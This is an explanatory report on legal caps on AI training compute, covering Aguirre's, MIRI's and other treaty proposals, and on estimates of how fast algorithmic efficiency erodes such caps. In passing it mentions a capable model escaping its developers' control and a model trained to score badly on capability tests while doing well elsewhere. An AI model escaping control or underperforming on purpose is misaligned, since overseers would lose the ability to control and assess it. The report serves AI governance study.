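# Keeping training-compute limits meaningful as AI algorithms become more efficient

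## What does a compute cap limit, and why does better software weaken it?

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. Several plans to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, depend on one. The most capable models have generally taken the most computation to train, so a ban on very large training runs should stop developers from building the most dangerous systems. But the computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling as researchers find better algorithms and training data. A few years later, a much smaller run produces a model as good as the old large one. A fixed cap therefore permits stronger systems every year, even if everyone obeys it.

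### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that go into producing a model. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a kind of scientific notation. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^24 FLOP, which is a trillion trillion operations.

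A similar-looking unit, FLOP/s, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare training compute to the distance a car has covered and FLOP/s to its speed. A compute cap limits the distance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in a week would take about 5,300 A100s. Running 530 of them for ten weeks would reach the same total, so both runs would count equally under a cap.

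For language models, a rule of thumb gives the total from two design choices:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

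One example in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for AI developers is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the Commission's figure. Another example estimates compute from hardware use, giving 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. That implies the chips ran at about half their rated speed, a reasonable assumption because chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data.

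Neither method specifies which computation to count. Developers first train a model in one very large run, called pre-training, and then refine it through post-training, such as practice at solving problems step by step. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because post-training usually added only about 1% to the computation when they wrote. The EU's AI Act also counts post-training and the computation used to generate artificial training data. The choice matters more now than in 2024. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. If a cap counted only pre-training, a developer could avoid it by moving work into post-training.

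### Why limit compute and not capability?

Advocates of a cap worry about what a model can do. But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and a rule meant to prevent a system has to apply before anyone builds it. Training compute can be calculated at that stage. A company planning a run that will cost millions of dollars works out the number of parameters and training tokens beforehand, so it knows how many FLOP the run will use.

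Training compute also helps predict how capable a model will be. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Models with lower loss also tend to do better at practical tasks. Heim and Koessler point out that companies that rent out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. A limit on test scores would be much easier to get around, because a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests and well at everything else, whereas using less compute with the same method produces a weaker model.

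The case for limiting compute depends heavily on the qualifier "for a given method", and it has other weaknesses. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, still call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. Training compute also leaves out inference, the computation spent on running a finished model. Developers can often get better answers from the same model by letting it reason for longer, and a training total doesn't count that extra computation.

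### Caps and triggers

Most laws that mention training compute use it to trigger regulation, whereas a compute cap forbids the training run itself. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can argue that the model is harmless, and training it is legal either way. A 2023 US executive order imposed reporting duties above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Proposals for compute caps differ a good deal on where to set the limit.

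Heim and Koessler think compute is too crude a measure to settle most precautions by itself. They would use a compute threshold as a first filter to pick out models for closer evaluation, which would then determine what precautions the developer must take. They would allow some precautions based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Pistillo and colleagues also treat a threshold as a trigger for scrutiny. Their position is a serious objection to caps, which impose the most drastic requirement available, a ban on training, based on an admittedly rough measure. A cap will block some runs that would have produced harmless models, and no later test can correct that mistake because those models will never be trained.

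The reply depends on how bad the worst case is. Someone who thinks a sufficiently capable model could be stolen, or could escape its developers' control, will not be reassured by a plan to build it first and test it afterwards. They would prefer a crude measure that works in advance to a precise one that comes too late. Whether they are right depends mostly on how likely such a model is, which cannot be determined by calculating training compute.

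Caps and triggers also fail differently when their thresholds go out of date. If a trigger is too high, regulators miss models they would have wanted to examine, though they may have other ways to catch them. The Commission, for example, can classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. But a cap that is too high lets developers legally build the system it was meant to prevent.

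### The curve moves left

On a chart with training compute along the bottom and capability up the side, the line slopes upward because more compute produces more capability. An essay in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI describes a better way to train, or to filter the training text, as shifting the whole line to the left. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain. If the gain is a factor of four, developers can reach every capability level on the old line with a quarter of the compute.

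The same shift also helps a developer who is not allowed to use more compute. The line on the chart is now higher at a fixed amount of compute, so a developer who uses the same FLOP as before gets a model that would have needed four times as many under the old methods. This is the idea behind effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date.

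Suppose efficiency grows by a factor g every year. A capability that needs R FLOP today will then need, after t years,

R / g^t

and a fixed cap of C FLOP will permit an effective compute of

C × g^t

measured in today's FLOP. With g = 3, for instance, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today takes about 3.7 × 10^24 three years from now. Over the same three years, a cap at 10^24 comes to permit what 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP would buy today. Small differences in g matter enormously, because the factor compounds. After five years it is 32 if efficiency doubles annually, 243 if it triples and 100,000 if it grows tenfold. Published estimates of the rate span that whole range and more, so a good deal hangs on measuring it well.

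Two OpenAI models illustrate what the shift has meant in practice. GPT-3, the company's flagship of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. In August 2025 the company released gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training took 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b and almost ten times fewer for gpt-oss-20b, or roughly 210,000. At the H100's full rated speed, 210,000 hours would be roughly 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, it would be about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as GPT-3.

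So the two models had about the same training compute. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 44% when the test came out in 2020, compared with 25% for random guessing. OpenAI reports scores of 80.4% to 85.3% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on how long the user lets it reason. A cap of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, for example, would have allowed both models.

The developers used the operations differently. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, used all of them on every token, and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The newer model has 20.9 billion parameters, of which only 3.6 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Epoch AI compares its MMLU score with the trend in scores as compute increased across earlier GPT models, and estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of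 2 to 5 a year, which compounds to a factor of 32 to about 3,000 over five years.

That range is wide, and even the low end warrants some caution. Part of the newer model's lead comes from reasoning at length, which takes extra inference compute with every use, although the model is far ahead of GPT-3 even at its lowest reasoning setting. MMLU also tests general knowledge, and the gain could be smaller on tasks further from the training data. The comparison does show that one can infer little about a model's ability from its FLOP figure without knowing when and how it was trained.

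The two formulas are also simplifications. They assume the efficiency gain is the same at every scale, so the line on the chart moves without changing slope. Some techniques help much more in large runs than in small ones, so they have no single g. Epoch AI also flags a problem with distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Distillation can let a developer match the larger model with far less compute, but it may not help them surpass the best existing model. If it doesn't, the first formula would hold but the second, which describes what a cap permits, would fail.

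### More actors, or new capabilities?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. For example, training a program to classify images from a standard collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model.

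They illustrate this with three kinds of developer: a large company at the frontier, a smaller company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can build a model with a certain dangerous ability, called Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large company can build one first, followed some time later by the smaller company and eventually by the individual. By then the large company can do things that nobody else can, and it keeps its lead unless performance hits a ceiling.

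Their model uses dollars, so it combines the effects of better software and cheaper chips. A cap is set in FLOP, which separates the two. Cheaper chips let more developers afford a training run of C operations, but they don't change the capability that run can reach. Better software raises that capability.

A cap meant to prevent superintelligence targets the performance effect. Nobody has built a superintelligent system, so the cap has to stop a well-funded developer from reaching a new capability. It does little to stop existing capabilities from spreading to more people, because anyone may train below the limit and the compute needed to match an earlier leading model is falling. The cap does block the leading developers' usual route to new capabilities, which is to use more compute than anyone has used before. They can still pursue new capabilities by getting more out of each operation.

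The access effect still influences how hard a cap is to enforce. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing a few large developers addresses the most severe risks, at least for a time, because those developers reach new capabilities first. A cap weakens that assumption by holding the largest companies to the same maximum as everyone else. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation for a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $7 million in 2024. Many companies could afford that, even with the added cost of staff and failed experiments. If the cap were set at that level, any of them that found a better algorithm might be the first to reach a dangerous new capability.

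## What limits have been proposed, and do they provide for change?

Published plans for a cap on training compute set the limit anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Dozens of existing models used more compute than the lowest of these limits, but no model built by early 2025 had exceeded the highest. Every plan that gives a figure anticipates changes to it and cites better algorithms as a reason. The plans differ in who would change the limit and in how much of the procedure they spell out.

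### A limit above every existing model

Physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2024) argued for a worldwide limit on the computation that goes into any one AI system. *Keep the Future Human*, a much longer version of the essay published in March 2025, proposes banning training above 10^27 FLOP and inference faster than 10^20 FLOP/s, which is roughly the combined speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would also have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.

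A limit on total training compute does not cover inference. The speed limit partly makes up for this, though a slower system could still work on a problem for longer.

Under the plan, the US government would first ask companies, on national security grounds, to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would cover companies based in the US, doing business there or using chips made there. Within about a year, the US would require companies to register runs above 10^25 FLOP, and chips in large clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The US, China and other countries able to make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the last stage, chips would report their use directly to that agency, and the limits it agreed with member countries would be legally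 binding.

Only this last stage comes with a rule for changing the limit. According to Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the agency could lower it "if necessary to compensate for better algorithms etc." The agency could also raise it, but the suggested standard is very demanding, something like a provable guarantee of safety. Aguirre gives no review schedule, voting rule or formula tying the limit to measurements of efficiency. For the years before the agency exists, the essay describes the limits only as "adjustable as appropriate", which leaves any changes to whichever governments have adopted them.

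In a footnote, Aguirre explains that a better understanding of how capability grows with compute might justify a cap higher or lower than 10^27, and that the figure was larger than the training compute of any existing system. This is a good reason to expect that the cap wouldn't disrupt existing products, but it doesn't show that a 10^27 run would be safe. Aguirre accepts that the cap, which is mainly meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems. Only a much lower cap could prevent AI at about the level of human experts, so the essay relies on licensing and strict liability to deal with it. Strict liability makes developers pay for harm even if nobody proves them careless.

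The 2024 version had lower limits, 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^16 FLOP/s for inference. Aguirre estimated that GPT-4 had taken about 10^25 FLOP to train, and thought this amount might mark the boundary between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them. The inference limit was based on an estimate that such a model needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person does.

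Between the two versions, the training limit rose tenfold and the speed limit ten-thousandfold, while algorithms were improving. The footnote gives no reason for the increases. A change of purpose may explain part of them. In 2024 Aguirre wanted the cap to stop AI that outperforms most people across a wide range of tasks, but by 2025 the proposal relied partly on liability and licensing to do that. Still, nobody had shown that larger systems were safe, which is the condition Aguirre would set for the future agency to raise the limits.

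Aguirre recognizes that better software could undermine compute limits. The essay cites a finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the most capable AI systems followed the same trend, Aguirre writes, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". Governments might then need a lower limit, or rules based directly on risk or capability.

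### Charging a model for its teacher

A cap also needs a rule for what counts toward it, and Aguirre's is unusually strict. It uses what the essay calls the compute causal graph. For any output of an AI model, the graph contains every computation that could have changed that output if its own result had been different. That includes running the model, training it and preparing its data. If another AI model produced some of the data, the graph also includes that model's training, the training of any models that contributed to it, and so on. The chain stops where a person has significantly changed the material. A model's training compute is the total FLOP in its graph.

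Suppose a developer trains a large model with 8 × 10^26 FLOP, has it write training text, and uses the text to train a small model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Each run is below the limit of 10^27 FLOP. But the small model's total includes the large model's, so it comes to at least 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, which makes the small model illegal. Similarly, a company that fine-tunes an existing model starts from that model's full total and adds its own computation.

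Distillation therefore can't bring a model under the limit, because the smaller "student" model always counts for more than its teacher.

The rule does not cover other kinds of progress. A more efficient network design adds nothing to the graph. If a developer trains many trial models and people choose which to keep, the discarded ones don't count either. A laboratory could therefore use far more than 10^27 FLOP searching for better algorithms, as long as no model it kept had a total above the limit.

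The rule would also be hard to apply exactly. People edit AI-written text and post it online, where developers collect it by the trillions of words, and no one can check which edits were significant. Aguirre would assume a connection unless there is a clear reason to rule one out. Developers would start with documented, good-faith estimates and later move to cryptographic records of the computation behind each output.

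### A limit below the frontier

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, wants a cap a thousand times lower. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted the text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It has several thresholds:

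- Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques on an approved list.
- Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, apart from exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.
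- Post-training would have its own limit of 10^23 FLOP. This would also apply to any further training of models made before the agreement.

To support the limits on training, the draft would bar anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At full rated speed, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and 730 days to perform 10^24, so a developer using a small unmonitored cluster to break the training ban would need at least two years. If better algorithms made 10^23 operations enough to train the same model, the time would fall to 73 days, and the permitted cluster size would have to come down along with the training limit. The draft allows for changes to both.

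Some developers were already using more compute than the 10^24 FLOP limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. The agreement would leave these in use, partly because anyone can download many of them and governments could not recall the copies. For a time, people could use stronger models than anyone could legally train. Scher and colleagues point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

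Their accounting is looser than Aguirre's in one respect. They define a training run as computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so a teacher model's training would not count toward the student's total, although inspectors would see the data and could refuse the run. The rule is strict about number formats, however. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and a developer might claim that such operations should count for less. The agreement would count either the actual number of operations or the equivalent at 16-bit precision, whichever was higher.

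### Why MIRI chose 10^24

The same team explains in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that it made this choice mainly because nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. Scaling laws don't provide the answer, because they predict loss rather than particular abilities, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same, although both are improving quickly.

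MIRI concludes that the limit should be well below the level of models already known to be tolerable, because danger lies somewhere above that level and no one knows how far. The team didn't think the leading models of 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense, but it saw signs that the danger might be close. AI companies had begun to say that they couldn't rule out their models helping novices make biological or chemical weapons, and anecdotal reports suggested that AI was speeding up research inside the companies.

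The team also wanted a margin for algorithmic progress, because it expected the agreement to take effect only one or two years later. It cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and noted that newer data suggested a much faster rate. Even at the threefold rate, a 10^24 FLOP run two years later would match a 9 × 10^24 FLOP run using 2025 methods, which is almost twice the compute used to train gpt-oss-120b. A two-year delay would use up most of the margin that made 10^24 look cautious.

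MIRI acknowledges that the low figure has drawbacks. A limit that is too low forgoes a great deal of benefit, and small runs are harder to detect than large ones. A run of 10^26 FLOP might involve 100,000 chips, while one of 10^24 might involve 1,000. MIRI gave detection less weight than safety and concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find every cluster of 16 H100s.

One reader of the post warned that governments might reject a ban so far below the thresholds in their own laws, which are 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California. Those thresholds trigger duties rather than bans, so they are weak evidence about where a ban should be, but the political warning is harder to dismiss. Another reader thought that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence with the right algorithm. A single H100 could perform that much computation in a little over a day, and no inspector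 could prevent it. MIRI can't rule this out, and describes its own threshold as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the algorithms available when the agreement begins.

### Who could change MIRI's figures

The agreement would create a technical body, led by a director-general, to propose changes to the thresholds. An executive council would sit above it, with the United States and China as its only members at first. Either country could veto a change.

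If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general could immediately change a threshold for thirty days. The council would have to approve keeping the new threshold after that, so an emergency reduction would lapse if either country objected.

The technical body would monitor every legal training run above 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, explains that the body could also test new models to update the thresholds. Its staff should be able to see if models trained with the same number of FLOP kept improving. A conference would also review the whole agreement every three years. MIRI would restrict research on more efficient training as well, rather than rely only on lowering the limit.

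A related draft appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Article IV of that draft would let a two-thirds majority of an executive council grant exceptions to the training rules. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the director-general decides which activities are safe enough for an exception, and either the US or China can veto the decision.

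The figures haven't changed in 2026. MIRI's May summary repeats all of them, and the shorter version that Scher and colleagues presented at a conference this year keeps the thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The website of Keep the Future Human still gives 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s. Both plans base their numbers on comparisons with the models of 2025. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, training at MIRI's 10^24 FLOP threshold can now achieve roughly what required DeepSeek-V3's training compute a year ago.

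### Annual reviews and a twenty-year ban

An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap also starts at 10^24 FLOP. It would forbid countries to develop, possess or use any AI system above that "Moratorium Threshold", whereas MIRI would let people keep the models they already have. Systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would be legal but regulated. Of the proposals, this draft explains most explicitly why the limit must change. Its parties would formally recognize that dangerous AI will need less computation over time, because of better algorithms and even because of better prompting.

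Its parties would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. These reviews wouldn't guarantee a reduction, and the draft has no rule for what happens if governments disagree. The parties would also negotiate the creation of an international agency with the power to adjust the threshold. The agency could lift the moratorium if there were compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

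The first phase of *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, is meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. *Local detours on a narrow path* calls this phase a moratorium on the most powerful models. The plan's executive summary contains no FLOP figure and no procedure for lowering one. Aguirre, who endorses the plan, says it would send all frontier development through a single international body and use outright prohibitions where *Keep the Future Human* uses graduated restrictions. One of the plan's conditions is that AI systems must not improve other AI systems.

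Even if the compute needed for a capability halved only once a year, it would fall by a factor of about a million over 20 years, so a fixed FLOP limit could hardly last as long as the plan requires. One reader similarly objected that regulating and monitoring large data centers doesn't easily stop algorithms from improving.

Other treaty proposals do not include a ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a compute threshold above which developers would face rigorous oversight, including audits of their models, security and management.

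The table compares the three plans that have a numerical cap.

| Plan | Training limit | What counts | Who may change it | On what ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) | 10^27 FLOP, plus 10^20 FLOP/s for inference | Everything in the compute causal graph, including a teacher's training | A future international agency, in discussion with member countries | Lower for better algorithms; raise if safety is shown, for example by provable guarantees |
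| MIRI's agreement (Scher and colleagues) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | Computation that adjusts a model's parameters | The technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto; the director-general alone for thirty days | New evidence about AI, including model tests; a security risk for emergency changes |
| Earlier draft treaty for a global cap | 10^24 FLOP | Computation needed to develop the system, in 32-bit operations | A future agency, with yearly reviews by member countries | Adjust for algorithmic and other progress; lift on compelling evidence of safety |

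## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

The compute needed for a language model to reach a given capability probably falls several-fold every year, but nobody knows the rate well. Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain run from about 2.5× to 60×. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Aaron Scher of MIRI, who have both published measurements, give best guesses of 10× and 20× respectively, and both give ranges that start at 2×.

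To measure the rate, researchers need to know when each model came out, how much compute its training used and how capable it is. Companies often don't disclose the compute figure. A single test can rarely track capability for long, because most tests become too easy within a year or two. Methods for estimating the rate differ mainly in how they deal with these two problems, and the choice of method greatly affects the estimate.

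### Retraining image classifiers

The most direct way to measure the fall is to fix a level of ability and see how little compute newer methods need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image classifiers, programs that label what a photograph shows, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, AlexNet's top five guesses included the correct label 79.1% of the time.

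Hernandez and Brown trained public versions of later networks, mostly with default settings, and counted the operations until each one matched AlexNet. They calculated the total by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them. EfficientNet, a 2019 network, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, so it used 44 times less compute. The compute needed therefore halved every 16 months over seven years, a fall of about 1.7× a year.

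Even this simple measurement depends on small choices. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. The rate also varied between tasks. In machine translation, the same researchers found a 61-fold reduction in compute over three years, or about 4× a year.

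Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model instead and estimated a faster rate for image classifiers, with the compute requirement halving about every nine months. That is about 2.5× a year, the same rate that Aguirre cites.

### Adding dates to a scaling law

Retraining hundreds of large language models would cost far too much. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, mostly relied on results that other researchers had already published. They analyzed 231 models from 2012 to 2023, looking at how well each one predicted text from Wikipedia and from another standard collection, the Penn Treebank. They started from a known scaling law:

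loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became, and the other two terms shrink as the model and data grow.

Ho and colleagues then added the date to the equation. They assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more useful at a steady annual rate, so a model from 2020 performs like a somewhat larger model from 2019 trained on somewhat more text. If two models have the same size and amount of data but the newer one predicts text better, they attribute the difference to better algorithms or better data. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, adding the growth rates for parameters and tokens gives a growth rate for compute.

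"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates, in its preferred model, that the compute requirement halves every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a fall of about 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×). People who say that the requirement falls threefold a year are usually citing this study.

The estimate is uncertain mainly because software and compute improved together over the period, which makes their contributions hard to separate. The team tried around 90 versions of the equation. The ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a similar central figure but a much wider interval, with the compute needed halving every 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI has since used updated data to recalculate the interval as 1.5× to 64× a year, with the central estimate still at about 3×. The study also covers only pre-training, and its data end before the first reasoning models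 came out in 2024.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Predicting Wikipedia text is very different from writing software or solving mathematics problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a broader measure of capability, intended to work over several years. No model has a score on every test, but many have scores on some of the same ones, and this overlap makes it possible to estimate a capability number for each model and a difficulty number for each test. A model should score about 50% on a test whose difficulty equals the model's capability. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has a capability of 2.65.

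The team then related capability to compute:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps when nothing else changes, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The logarithm is the natural one. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate k from models that differ in compute but share their algorithms and data. The team had data on four models from each of three generations of Meta's Llama series. The average k for these 12 models is 0.168, so ten times more compute raises capability by about 0.39.
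2. Use k to work out b for each model that was among the most capable when it came out, leaving out distilled models. Among these, b rose by 0.297 a year.
3. Convert that rise into compute. Raising capability by 0.297 through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168) times as much, or about six times. The compute requirement therefore falls by about 6× a year.

The estimated rate depends on k, and 12 models are not many to estimate it from. The Llama 2 models alone give a k of 0.20 and an annual rate of 4×, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20×. The rate is higher when k is lower because the formula attributes more of the progress to software if extra compute seems to help less. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 is different, and they trust its result less. Allowing for statistical error within each generation, their range is 1× (no progress) to 50×.

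They tried several other methods on the same data. A regression that estimates k and the annual improvement together gives 20× a year, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×, though it also has trouble separating the effects of software and compute. Estimating k from every model with a known compute figure, rather than only Llama models, gives 2.7× or 3.5× a year, depending on which models count as the frontier. These estimates are probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so the method attributes some of the effect of software to compute.

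The team also compared models directly. Within each narrow band of capability, they identified models that used less compute than any earlier model in the band, and measured how fast this minimum fell. In the ten bands with enough data, it fell by between 2× and 400× per year, with a median of 10×.

Ho and colleagues put this comparison in an appendix because they consider it less reliable than their main method. It can give very inaccurate estimates when models that perform similarly come out close together. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

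### Lines through record-low budgets

Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, thinks direct comparison deserves more weight than the Llama-based method because it uses more models and makes fewer assumptions. Scher's own direct comparison, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), measures catch-up progress, meaning how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. It doesn't measure how far software improvements raise the best capability anyone can reach.

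The capability scores come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used tests, and the compute figures come from Epoch AI's database. The data include distilled models because developers can use existing models to train new ones.

For a score of 20, for example, Scher found the first model in the data to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. There were eight of these record holders between March 2023 and July 2025. When their compute is plotted against date on a scale of powers of ten, the best straight line through the eight points falls by a factor of 8.6 a year. Scher fitted 12 such lines, one for every fifth point on the index from 5 to 60.

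The median of the 12 rates is 16× a year. Scher also calculated an average, using subjective weights that favored levels with more data, and got 57×. Most of the gap between the two figures comes from the line for a score of 45, which gives a rate of 30,000× a year because the record fell so quickly between February and September 2025. Without that line, the weighted average would be about 25× and the median would still be about 16×, so the median looks like the better summary.

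Errors in the compute figures can also greatly distort the estimated rate. If someone underestimates a model's compute, that model falsely appears to set a record for low compute, which makes the trend line too steep. Early versions of the analysis gave rates such as 200×, until Scher corrected the figures for a couple of models.

Scher also took earlier studies into account and reached an overall estimate of 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Scher had previously believed the 3× figure.

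As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, scored higher with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, 11 times less. An 11-fold reduction should take about 7 months if the compute needed falls 60× a year, and more than 10 months if it falls 16× a year.

The pair fits the higher rate, but it is weak evidence. Scher picked two models that were unusually efficient for their time, and the newer one gets its best results by reasoning at length. It generated about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two models were also close in ability before post-training.

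### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, argued with Scher about these results online. Shah suspected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were producing the high figures. Shah thought their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less. Shah thought there should be separate figures for catching up with models like these and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

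When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. Shah accepted that the models weren't the main cause, but still considered this a big change from dropping two data points.

Scher's answer to Shah's complaint about the spread of the results was weaker. Depending on which compute estimates Scher included, the rate for a single capability level ranged from 1.15× to more than 10^16× a year. Shah took this as a sign that the method is too sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter. Scher replied that it was a reason not to trust any exact number, and that even the lower results were generally above 3× a year.

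Shah also gave reasons to think the method overstates catch-up progress. Developers increasingly tune their models to popular tests, and more test questions end up in training data over time. Newer models' scores also depend more on inference compute, which the method doesn't count. Scher agreed that the problems with tests were important limitations, but was less worried about inference. Running a model on a dangerous task usually costs little compared with what a malicious group could spend, so Scher cares more about whether the model can do the task at all. Shah replied that the cost of running a model does matter for the hardest work that is currently worth paying for.

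Scher and Shah disagreed less than this suggests. Shah agreed that 3× a year was too low for catch-up progress. He also thought Scher's rates of 16× to 26× a year at several capability levels were reasonable or slightly high as a measure of how fast the compute needed for a given test score was falling.

Both of them also made a forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on September 29, 2025, had scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The question was how little training compute any model would have needed to reach 65 by the same date in 2026:

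- Scher predicted 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% interval of 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24.
- Shah predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% interval of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

These amount to falls of 20× and about 13× in a year. The date has now passed, but neither Scher nor Shah appears to have published a result. Checking the forecasts would require compute figures for the most efficient new models and scores from the same version of the index. Scher expected the index's mix of tests to change.

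A result would probably not have done much to show whether Shah or Scher was closer, since Shah's whole interval lies inside Scher's. But it could have usefully tested the older 3× estimate, because at that rate the lowest figure would have been about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above Shah's interval.

### Estimates from other data

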